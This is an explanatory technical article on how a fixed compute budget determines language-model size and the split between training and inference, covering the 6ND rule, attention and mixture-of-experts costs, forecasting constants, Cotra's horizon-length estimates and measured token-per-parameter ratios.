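# How a Compute Budget Sets Model Size and the Split Between Training and Inference

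## Parameters, datapoints and the operations they cost

Developers use computing power, or "compute", first to train an AI model, typically for weeks or months on thousands of chips, and then to run it for as long as people want to use it. Running the model is called "inference". Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Before training starts, a developer with a fixed compute budget must decide how large to make the model and how much compute to reserve for inference. These decisions depend on each other because a larger model uses more compute for every word it handles, both in training and in inference.

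Three rules of thumb can be used to estimate roughly how large a model should be and how to split compute between training and inference. They give the number of operations per parameter, the number of training datapoints per parameter, and the rate at which extra training compute can replace inference compute. The operations per parameter come first because the rest of the calculation depends on them, and finding them only requires counting multiplications and additions.

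These quantities have many digits, so people write them as powers of ten. A billion is $10^9$ and a trillion is $10^{12}$. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3, since 3.16 squared is about 10. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. A chip that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a day. A thousand such chips could train GPT-3 in three to four days at full speed, though chips never sustain full speed in practice.

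### Terms

A model is a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output, together with the adjustable numbers it uses, called parameters. $N$ is the number of parameters. The straight line $y = ax + b$ is a model with $N = 2$. GPT-3 has $N = 1.75 \times 10^{11}$. Nearly all the parameters of a large language model are weights, which are numbers that multiply something.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un" and "helpful". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained its models on 16.2 billion words of web text, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

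A datapoint is one unit of training data, and $D$ is the number of datapoints. For a language model, a datapoint is one token, because the model learns to predict each token in the training text. In other kinds of training, a datapoint can be much bigger, such as a whole game of Go that ends in a win or a loss.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability $p$, its loss at that position is $-\ln p$, and researchers average these losses over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39.

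A forward pass runs the model once, from input to prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the software works back from the loss through every step of the computation to find how much the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Running a finished model takes only forward passes.

A dense model uses all of its parameters in every forward pass. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and a small selector sends each token through only a few of them. A mixture-of-experts model with 800 billion parameters that uses 100 billion of them on any one token has 100 billion active parameters and is usually said to have 8x sparsity.

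### One small matrix by hand

Nearly all current language models follow a design called the transformer, a stack of similar layers. Most of the work inside a layer consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights, so one small matrix is enough to show where the cost comes from. Take a matrix $W$ with six weights and an input $x$ with three numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot1+1\cdot2+3\cdot3\\1\cdot1+4\cdot2+2\cdot3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13\\15\end{pmatrix}$$

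Each weight multiplies one input number, which makes six multiplications. A chip normally adds each product to a running total that starts at zero, which makes six additions. The forward pass through this matrix therefore takes 12 FLOP, or 2 per weight. This follows the convention of counting the addition to zero at the start of each row. A strict count would leave those out and give four additions, but in a real model, where a row may hold 8,192 weights, the difference is one addition in 8,192.

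Now the backward pass. The later layers hand back, for each of the two outputs, a number for how fast the loss rises as that output rises. Suppose the numbers are $1$ and $-2$: the loss would fall if the first output were smaller and the second larger. From these the software has to work out how the loss responds to each weight. A weight affects the loss through the input it multiplies and the output it feeds, so the answer for each weight is the product of those two numbers:

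$$\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot1&1\cdot2&1\cdot3\\-2\cdot1&-2\cdot2&-2\cdot3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\-2&-4&-6\end{pmatrix}$$

That takes six multiplications. The software then adds the six results to the running totals for the other tokens in the batch, which takes six additions. So far the backward pass has used 12 FLOP.

The backward pass also computes how the loss responds to each of the three inputs, which the previous layer needs because those inputs were its outputs. Each input affected both outputs, so the sums run down the columns of $W$: $2\cdot1+1\cdot(-2)=0$ for the first input, $1\cdot1+4\cdot(-2)=-7$ for the second and $3\cdot1+2\cdot(-2)=-1$ for the third. This uses all six weights again and takes another 12 FLOP. The backward pass therefore takes 24 FLOP, twice as many as the forward pass, and the two together take 36 FLOP, or 6 per weight.

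Updating the weights adds almost nothing to the operation count, because it happens once at the end of each batch, not once per token. A large model's batch can hold over a million tokens, so even a few dozen operations per weight are negligible when averaged over those tokens.

### From the matrix to a training run

The same count applies to every weight in the model. A forward pass costs about $2N$ FLOP per token, a backward pass about $4N$, and a training token therefore about $6N$. Kaplan and colleagues set out this accounting for transformers, and with $D$ tokens it gives the training budget $C$:

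$$C \approx 6ND$$

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the product is $6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11} = 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. OpenAI's published total is $3.14 \times 10^{23}$. This agreement is weak evidence for the rule, since developers normally get such totals by counting operations in the same way rather than measuring them.

$D$ counts every token processed, including repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which covers developers who reuse text because they have too little, gives the training compute as $6 \cdot N \cdot U_D \cdot (1+R_D)$, where $U_D$ is the number of unique tokens and $R_D$ is the number of repetitions. A developer who goes through 100 billion tokens four times therefore needs the compute for 400 billion. When a datapoint is longer than a token, the compute grows with the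 number of passes it requires. For example, a game with 200 moves, at one forward and one backward pass per move, takes about $1{,}200N$ operations. Reinforcement learning on a language model also takes compute to generate the text that the model learns from.

Inference takes $2N$ FLOP per token, for the tokens in the user's question as well as those in the answer. This assumes that the software keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, as practically all of it does, so that each token goes through the model once. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer would take GPT-3 about $1{,}500 \times 3.5\times10^{11}$, or $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. A chip that does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s could do that arithmetic in half a second, but the real wait is longer because the chip also spends time reading the weights from its memory.

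A training token thus costs three times as much as an inference token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add up the bill for a model's whole life as

$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

where $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the inference demand, meaning all the tokens that the model reads and writes for its users. The two terms are equal when $D_{\text{inf}} = 3D$. For GPT-3 that point comes at 900 billion tokens of use. At a billion tokens a day it takes about two and a half years to get there, and at ten billion a day three months.

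Suppose a developer has $10^{24}$ FLOP in total and uses half of it for training. By these two expressions, a model with 100 billion parameters can train on about 830 billion tokens and then process 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. A model with 10 billion parameters can train on about 8.3 trillion tokens and then process 25 trillion. Both plans use the same amount of compute. To choose between them, the developer has to know how good each model would be, which can't be determined by counting operations.

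### Where the count is off

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, made $6ND$ the standard tool for this kind of planning and also tested its accuracy. They added up every transformer operation they thought worth counting and compared the total with $6ND$ for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The total ranged from 1% below $6ND$, at 6.8 billion parameters, to 10% above it, at 305 million.

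Published FLOP totals for training runs are reliable to only about one significant figure. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues give $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while an earlier paper gave $5.76 \times 10^{23}$. With Gopher's roughly 300 billion training tokens, $6ND$ gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$.

Part of the looseness comes from how $N$ is counted. Every language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up a list takes almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of $N$ because their results were more regular without it, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists this among the differences between the two studies. The choice makes no practical difference for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it makes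 a large difference for small models. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the Kaplan count is 93.5% lower at 5.2 million parameters, 30% lower at 109 million and 8% lower at 902 million. The definition therefore matters much more to researchers, who fit their scaling laws on small models, than to someone pricing a large training run.

#### Attention

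The more serious gap in the $2N$ estimate is attention, the part of each layer in which the current token draws on the tokens before it. Let $d$ be the width of the model, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token inside it. For each earlier token, a layer compares two lists of length $d$ to decide how relevant that token is, which takes $2d$ FLOP, and then adds a weighted copy of a third list to a running sum, which takes another $2d$. These operations combine lists that come from the text and use no parameters, so $2N$ doesn't include them. The FLOP they require grow with the amount of text.

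Each earlier token therefore adds $4d$ FLOP per layer. In a text of $n_{\text{ctx}}$ tokens the average token has half of the text before it, so the average forward pass costs

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d$$

which is the formula in Kaplan and colleagues. They also show when the second term is safe to drop. In a standard transformer each layer has about $12d^2$ weights: $4d^2$ in the matrices that prepare the lists for attention and combine the results, and $8d^2$ in the block that follows. So $N \approx 12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d^2$, and dividing the second term by the first leaves $n_{\text{ctx}}/12d$. Attention is cheap as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the width of the model.

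Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, to test their predictions. For this model, $2N$ is $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, and the attention term grows as follows.

| Length of text (tokens) | Attention, average FLOP per token | As a share of $2N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $2.6 \times 10^{9}$ | 2% |
| 30,000 | $3.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 28% |
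| 100,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | 940% |

The last token of a text draws on all the earlier ones, so it takes twice as many attention operations as the average token. These shares are therefore too low for a question about a very long document. But developers of newer models often shrink the attention term by limiting which earlier tokens a layer may draw on.

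Papers also differ in how they count it. The itemised list in Hoffmann and colleagues counts every token as attending to the full text, including the part after it, which doubles the figures above. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, take the Kaplan term as the number of operations for a token with $n_{\text{ctx}}$ others before it and then average over the text, which halves the figures. Their training compute is $6ND + 3\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d\,\tau\,D$, where $\tau$ is the length of the training texts, but they drop the second term because most training uses short texts. That is reasonable for training but a poor assumption for a model used mainly on long documents.

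Larger models are also wider, so at a fixed text length the attention share falls as models grow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives how fast it falls for models that keep the same proportions. Relative to $2N$, the attention term is proportional to the text length divided by $N^{1/3}$. A smaller term, for turning the model's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, is proportional to the vocabulary size divided by $N^{2/3}$. With eight times as many parameters, the attention share halves and the vocabulary share drops to a quarter. Longer texts raise the attention share, however. Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands.

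The $6ND$ rule can be inaccurate for models with unusual shapes, even on short texts. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep transformers, notes that the rule leaves out embeddings, attention and some smaller items, and uses a detailed count instead. One of its models, with 63 layers and a width of only 256, has 49.8 million parameters without embeddings and 75.5 million with them, and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The rule gives $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP using the smaller parameter count and $6.8 \times 10^{17}$ using the larger. The detailed count is $1.25 \times 10^{18}$, nearly three times the lower figure. Attention is negligible only when a text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width, which is about 3,000 tokens here, so a text of a few thousand tokens is long for this model.

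#### Mixture-of-experts models

The derivation also holds for a mixture-of-experts model if $N$ is the number of active parameters. A weight that the selector skips for a token is not multiplied by anything in the forward pass and needs no correction in the backward pass. The model with 800 billion parameters and 8x sparsity therefore takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token to run and $6 \times 10^{11}$ to train, the same as a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Using the total parameter count in $6ND$ overstates the training budget by a factor of eight. The inactive parameters still take up memory.

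### Other constants in circulation

Forecasters have used 1.5, 10 and 30 FLOP per parameter as well as 2, mostly because they count different things.

The 30 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Unlike a developer, Cotra started with a guess at the computation such a model would do, based on the human brain, and needed to convert it into a number of parameters. Her guess was centred on $10^{16}$ FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI's guide to the report, *grokking bioanchors*, defines this unit as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three to four words.

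Cotra estimated FLOP per parameter per subjective second by multiplying two ranges. The first was FLOP per parameter per forward pass. She agreed that each parameter in a simple network is used in one multiplication and one addition, but she estimated 1 to 100 FLOP across common designs. Image networks are at the high end because they apply the same weights at many places in a picture. The second range was 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second, which she chose after considering how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. The product is 0.1 to 1,000, with a logarithmic midpoint of 10, but she thought higher values were more likely because researchers would try to use fewer parameters. She chose 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30. Dividing $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second by that number gives roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters.

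The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* describes this step using "about 10 FLOPs" per parameter and arrives at $10^{15}$ parameters. The 10 FLOPs figure differs from Cotra's by a factor of three, but it is the better number for a transformer that processes text at reading speed. Such a model reads three to four words, or four to six tokens, per subjective second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that makes 8 to 11 FLOP per parameter per subjective second.

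Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) also uses 10 FLOP per parameter, but per forward pass. Dewey assumes each pass does one second of the brain's computation, so the unit is closer to Cotra's than it looks. Dewey takes $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP for a brain-second and gets models of $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ parameters. Using 2 instead of 10 would make the models five times larger, which is a small change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude.

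A missing constant causes a larger error elsewhere in the same estimate. To derive the best model size for a training budget, Dewey treats training compute as $N \times D$, leaving out the factor of 6. The resulting formula predicts 127 billion parameters for a model with GPT-3's budget, and some of its closeness to the actual 175 billion comes from that omission. With the constants from Kaplan and colleagues, the predicted size grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.57. Restoring the 6 is the same as dividing the budget by 6, which lowers the prediction by a factor of 2.8, to about 45 billion.

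A later forecasting spreadsheet uses 1.5 FLOP per parameter for one forward pass and credits the figure to Cotra's framework. But Cotra's 1.5 is an exponent, so the factor is $10^{1.5}$, or about 30, and it applies per second, not per forward pass. Most likely someone copied the exponent as though it were the factor. The error makes little difference because 1.5 is close to 2, the figure obtained by counting the operations.

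If a forward pass takes $k$ FLOP per parameter, training takes $3kND$ FLOP. For a given compute budget, the size of the model a developer can train is inversely proportional to $k$ if the amount of data is fixed, and to $\sqrt{k}$ if the data increases in proportion to the parameters. The table gives the results relative to $k = 2$.

| $k$ | Parameters, data fixed | Parameters, data in step with size | FLOP to run that second model on one token |
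|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 3.9 |

The difference between 1.5 and 2 is smaller than most other uncertainties in such a plan. The values 10 and 30 are harmless in the forecasts they come from, because estimates of the brain's computation there span several orders of magnitude. But they are wrong for per-token calculations on a transformer. Using 30 instead of 2 makes a training run with known $N$ and $D$ appear to need fifteen times as much compute as it does.

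## The rule of one datapoint per parameter

One simple assumption is that a model needs one datapoint per parameter, so $D = N$. Training then takes $6N^2$ FLOP, and the training budget alone determines the model's size. With $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the developer would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 290 billion tokens. This is a larger model trained on less text than in either of the two plans.

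Forecasters used this rule in the early 2020s, when it roughly matched the largest language models. It is a poor guide to language models now, since measurements published in 2022 put the best ratio nearer 20 tokens per parameter. A bigger model does need more data, as the rule assumes, but the ratio of one is unreliable because it depends on what counts as a datapoint.

### Why data should grow with parameters

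A straight line has two parameters, and two points determine it. With only one point, infinitely many lines fit equally well. Similarly, a curve with $N$ coefficients needs $N$ datapoints, because each datapoint supplies one equation and $N$ unknowns need $N$ equations. If the measurements are noisy, $N$ points are too few, because the curve fits the errors as well. Statisticians therefore prefer several datapoints per parameter, but the total they want still rises in proportion to $N$.

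Learning theory gives a more general version. Suppose a learner chooses among $n$ candidate rules, one of which is correct, and keeps only the candidates that agree with all $m$ examples it has seen. Haussler's theorem, which the course notes *Supervised Learning* present, gives the number of examples that is enough:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With that many examples, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that every surviving candidate errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. For ten candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the number needed is $10 \times (2.30 + 1.61)$, or about 40 examples.

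If the candidates are all the possible settings of a model with $N$ parameters, and each parameter takes up 16 bits, there are $2^{16N}$ candidates and $\ln n$ is about $11N$. The required number of examples therefore grows linearly with $N$, as the rule assumes, but it is far more than one per parameter. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 111 examples per parameter, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is ten times that.

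The theorem also guarantees only that this many examples are enough in the worst case. Fewer may do, and in practice neural networks learn useful things from far fewer. They can also memorise a training set with random labels, so the number of possible settings can't explain their success on real data. The statistical argument makes it plausible that data should grow in proportion to parameters, but it doesn't determine the constant.

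The constant came from the language models of the time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, a ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in late 2021, had a ratio of 1.1. These two models are weak evidence that a ratio of one is right. As Dewey notes in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, OpenAI used Kaplan and colleagues' results to guide how it trained GPT-3, so the model's ratio mostly reflects what researchers believed in 2020.

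No single paper seems to have introduced the rule. An early explicit use is in the third part of Cotra's report, dated July 2020, where she assumes "about one" datapoint per parameter in a side calculation about mice. Her main estimate uses a related but more careful rule.

### Cotra's data requirement

People had compared computers with brains long before Cotra. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs per second. That is a comparison of what it takes to *run* a mind. Cotra estimated the cost of training one, and for that she had to put a number on the data. Her formula, with $N$ for the parameters, is

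$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K N^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the compute the model uses per subjective second. $H$ is the effective horizon length, which is how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. $KN^{\alpha}$ is the number of such stretches of data that training requires. Cotra estimated this number from theory and from past training runs, and her worked example uses $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

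One datapoint in this scheme is one effective horizon, which might last a second or a year. The formula has no factor of three for the backward pass, unless $K$ includes it, but a factor of three matters little in an estimate this rough.

Because $\alpha$ is below one, the number of datapoints per parameter falls as models grow:

| Parameters | Datapoints, $1700N^{0.8}$ | Datapoints per parameter |
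|---|---|---|
| $7.5 \times 10^{8}$ (bytes in the human genome) | $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ | 29 |
| $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $6.5 \times 10^{10}$ | 22 |
| $1.75 \times 10^{11}$ (GPT-3) | $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ | 10 |
| $3 \times 10^{14}$ (Cotra's central estimate) | $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 2.2 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 |

Cotra's formula and the simple rule nearly agree for the brain-sized models she cared about, but not for GPT-3. The formula gives 1.7 trillion datapoints for GPT-3, and OpenAI trained it on less than a fifth of that number, even if each token counts as a datapoint.

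The difference matters in Cotra's calculation about mice. She first estimated the cost of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed it would need at least $3 \times 10^9$ parameters and $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second, which is between a bee and a mouse. She set its horizon at an hour because people need hours to get good at a game. The formula gives $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. (Her text uses $10^{11}$ as the parameter count, but only $3 \times 10^9$ reproduces her result.) At the 2020 price of about $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, that is about \$200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

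She then tried a rival hypothesis, that a model needs only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, or 750 million for a mouse. This time she assumed one hour-long datapoint per parameter instead of using her formula, and the cost fell to about \$2.7 million (she gives \$2.25 million). Laboratories could easily have spent that but had no such model, which she counted as "substantial evidence" against the hypothesis. But her own formula gives 29 datapoints per parameter at this size, which raises the cost to \$77 million. Because that was a large sum for an experiment in 2020, the absence of such a model is much weaker evidence.

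### How much the horizon moves the answer

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI suggests that the horizon for a true-or-false question about a sentence might be the length of the sentence. Astral Codex Ten contrasts a slot machine, which gives its result within a second, with founding a company, where the result may take ten years.

She divided the possibilities into three ranges and estimated the training compute for each, keeping everything else the same. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the result as $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, which makes it easy to check the figures people cite.

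| Horizon length | Middle of the range | $H \times 10^{30}$ FLOP | Median in Cotra's text | Centre in Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | $10^{31}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $3 \times 10^{37}$ | $10^{38}$ | $10^{37}$ |

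The last two columns differ by a factor of ten in the first and third rows, probably because of rounding. On a logarithmic scale, $3 \times 10^{31}$ is about halfway between $10^{31}$ and $10^{32}$, and $3 \times 10^{37}$ is about halfway between $10^{37}$ and $10^{38}$. From the first row to the third, the longer horizon alone multiplies the compute by a million. The medians in Cotra's text are roughly 30 million, 100 billion and 300 trillion times the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of GPT-3.

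Multiplying Cotra's central values for $F$ and the data requirement gives $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP per subjective second of horizon, not $10^{30}$. Her medians come from probability distributions in which the exponent $\alpha$ also varies, which may explain the gap.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn with today's training methods. She estimated that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet the model was still less useful than a person for nearly all jobs. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She thought researchers were unlikely to be able to write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to find it. Evolution found the human learning procedure by selecting among animals over whole generations, so it may take months or years of experience to tell which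 of two similar models learns better.

Short horizons can work because researchers can often get a useful signal much sooner. A person who knows what good work looks like can rate each step without waiting for the outcome, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Cotra gives the example of OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota. She estimates that a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the bot learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in quick fights made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

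Most work mixes skills of both kinds, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. If one datapoint in a hundred has a horizon of a year and the rest take seconds, the average is still three to four days. Cotra also tried a pattern in which a share $q$ of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. With $q = 0.8$ the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with $q = 0.2$ it is 4.4 years. She had no measurement of $q$. She ultimately put 15% of her total weight on short horizons, 30% on medium ones, 20% on long ones and the remaining 35% on other approaches.

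### The choice of unit

"One token" is a simpler definition of a datapoint than Cotra's, but it is chosen for convenience. In training, the software sends a whole passage of perhaps a thousand tokens through a language model at once, and a researcher could just as well call that passage one datapoint. GPT-3 has 1.7 datapoints per parameter if each token counts as one, but 0.0017 if each thousand-token passage does. Counted in subjective seconds, the same model with the same training has about 0.5, if the estimate of 3,000 years of reading is right.

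The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues shows why the unit drops out. They fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N_c$, $D_c$ and the two exponents are constants that they estimated from experiments. The amount of data enters only through the fraction $D_c/D$. Counting in passages of a thousand tokens divides both $D$ and $D_c$ by a thousand, and every predicted loss stays the same.

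Dewey works out the best balance from this law. Halving the model and doubling the data leaves the cost unchanged, so the best combination is the one where a small shift in either direction brings no gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D = D_c\,\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_N}\left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}$$

If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to $D/N = D_c/N_c$. The ideal ratio is then one measured constant divided by another, and because $D_c$ is a number of datapoints, the ratio depends on what counts as a datapoint. It can equal one only by coincidence or by a convenient choice of unit. If the exponents differ, there is no fixed ratio, because the best $D/N$ changes with the size of the model.

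The rule does practical damage when someone applies its ratio to a different unit of data. For the developer with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, one token per parameter gave a model with 290 billion parameters. If each datapoint is instead a thousand-token passage, the same rule gives 9 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens.

What counts as a datapoint is even more ambiguous for brains. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 32, and the brain has up to $10^{15}$ synapses, its closest equivalent to parameters. If each second is a datapoint, people learn from one datapoint per million synapses, which would make them extremely efficient learners. Neurons can fire up to about a thousand times a second, so if each millisecond is a datapoint, the ratio is one per thousand synapses. By a common estimate, the senses deliver about ten million bits a second. If each bit is a datapoint,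 the ratio is ten per synapse, which is more than GPT-3 had per parameter.

None of this matters to a developer who works on one task and measures data in one unit. The law gives the same model size and the same amount of text however the text is counted. It also supports the more modest claim that model and data should grow together. When one of them is far too small, it almost entirely determines the loss. For example, a model with $10^{15}$ parameters trained on $10^{12}$ tokens would do only slightly better than one with $10^{12}$ of each, so most of the extra parameters would be wasted.

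This gives Cotra's chain of reasoning some support. Suppose a task can't be done with fewer than $10^{15}$ parameters. Then it must also need the matching amount of data, because if much less data were enough, a smaller model would have reached the same performance. That inference is sound, but its premise, that some transformative task needs a model about as big as the brain, has to come from somewhere other than the scaling law. The law describes how to use a compute budget well and doesn't specify how good a model must be to run a company.

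One way to define a datapoint is to measure data by how long the model runs in training, so that multiplying parameters by data gives the compute directly. Counting tokens does this for language models. This makes compute easy to calculate, but it gives no reason to expect the same ratio of data to parameters for models that play games or control robots.

Cotra defines a datapoint as however much experience a task requires to tell better from worse, so a constant fitted on one task may hold for another. Dewey also accounts for differences between tasks, by letting $D_c$ vary from tasks with frequent, rich feedback to tasks where feedback is rare and poor. He estimates that models of $2 \times 10^{12}$ to $2 \times 10^{16}$ parameters need between $10^{12}$ and $10^{26}$ datapoints. At the two ends, that is half a datapoint per parameter and five billion, a range too wide for a single rule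 of thumb to be much use.

### Measuring a horizon

Everything then depends on $H$, which can be estimated in two ways. The first is to train many models of different sizes on the task and fit a scaling law. This gives a real measurement, but it takes a lot of compute and skill, and it only works for tasks that people already know how to train on. The fit also gives only the total amount of data, which is the product of $H$ and $K$, so separating them requires an independent estimate of one of them.

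The other way is to estimate the length of the feedback loops from the task itself, which probably gives too high a number. Someone learning to run a company finds out after some years whether it succeeded, but they learn mostly from earlier events, such as a meeting that went badly or a customer who left. Nobody has a method for breaking a long task into these shorter feedback loops and weighing them.

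Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that a task's horizon length predicts the compute needed to learn it. The post tentatively concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice for transformative AI. This is partly because horizons are so hard to measure, and partly because some techniques save compute. In curriculum learning, for example, a model starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones. Better measurement wouldn't solve this second problem, since a developer who finds a good curriculum has in effect shortened the task's horizon.

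*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* estimates compute without assuming a number of datapoints per parameter. It defines a model's performance by $k$, the length of output up to which a trained judge can't tell the model's work from a person's, and uses language-model scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for any chosen $k$. It assumes instead that a model which imitates people well enough over a long enough stretch can do their work.

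### How the estimate has aged

Cotra's report put the median date for transformative AI around 2050, and most forecasters now expect it sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the difference mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the retrospective cites an Epoch figure of 200%. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

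On this account, the horizon hardly affects the average date, because the high and low estimates cancel out. A version of the model that keeps only a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. The horizon matters more to anyone who has to pick one, because the centres of the short and long ranges are a factor of a million apart. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it takes almost eleven years to cover that difference, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes almost six.

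The retrospective also uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to judge between the ranges. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The retrospective considers the "seconds" estimate ruled out because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take many hours.

But METR's horizon is a property of finished models, while Cotra's is a property of the training signal. A model could learn from feedback on every token and still be able to work for a day. That would be evidence that a short training horizon is enough for long tasks, which is close to the opposite of what the retrospective infers. Current models aren't clear evidence either way, because developers train them first on single tokens and then, with reinforcement learning, on whole tasks that can run for many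 steps. Cotra's three ranges were meant to cover the question of how much each stage contributes to a model's ability to do long tasks.

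## Measured ratios of training tokens to parameters

Researchers can measure how much data a language model needs per parameter, without estimating a horizon, by training a few hundred small models and seeing which sizes did best for the compute they used. For dense models, the usual result is about 20 tokens per parameter, with good evidence up to roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP. That ratio may be too low at the larger budgets companies now use, and it is almost certainly too low for mixture-of-experts models.

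### Finding the best size for a budget

Suppose the budget is $10^{21}$ FLOP. Because $C = 6ND$, choosing a model size also fixes the amount of text. A model with one billion parameters gets 167 billion tokens, and one with ten billion gets 17 billion. Researchers train models of various sizes on this budget and record the final loss of each. The smallest models train on plenty of text but have too few parameters to make good use of it. The largest are still early in training when the compute runs out. A plot of loss against size is therefore U-shaped, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Researchers call this curve an isoFLOP profile because every model on it used the same number of FLOP. They repeat the process at several budgets to see how the best size changes.

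To predict what happens at budgets nobody has tried, they fit a formula to all the losses together. Most people use the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by using a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by using a limited number of training tokens. All five constants come from the fit, so they change with the training text and the training method.

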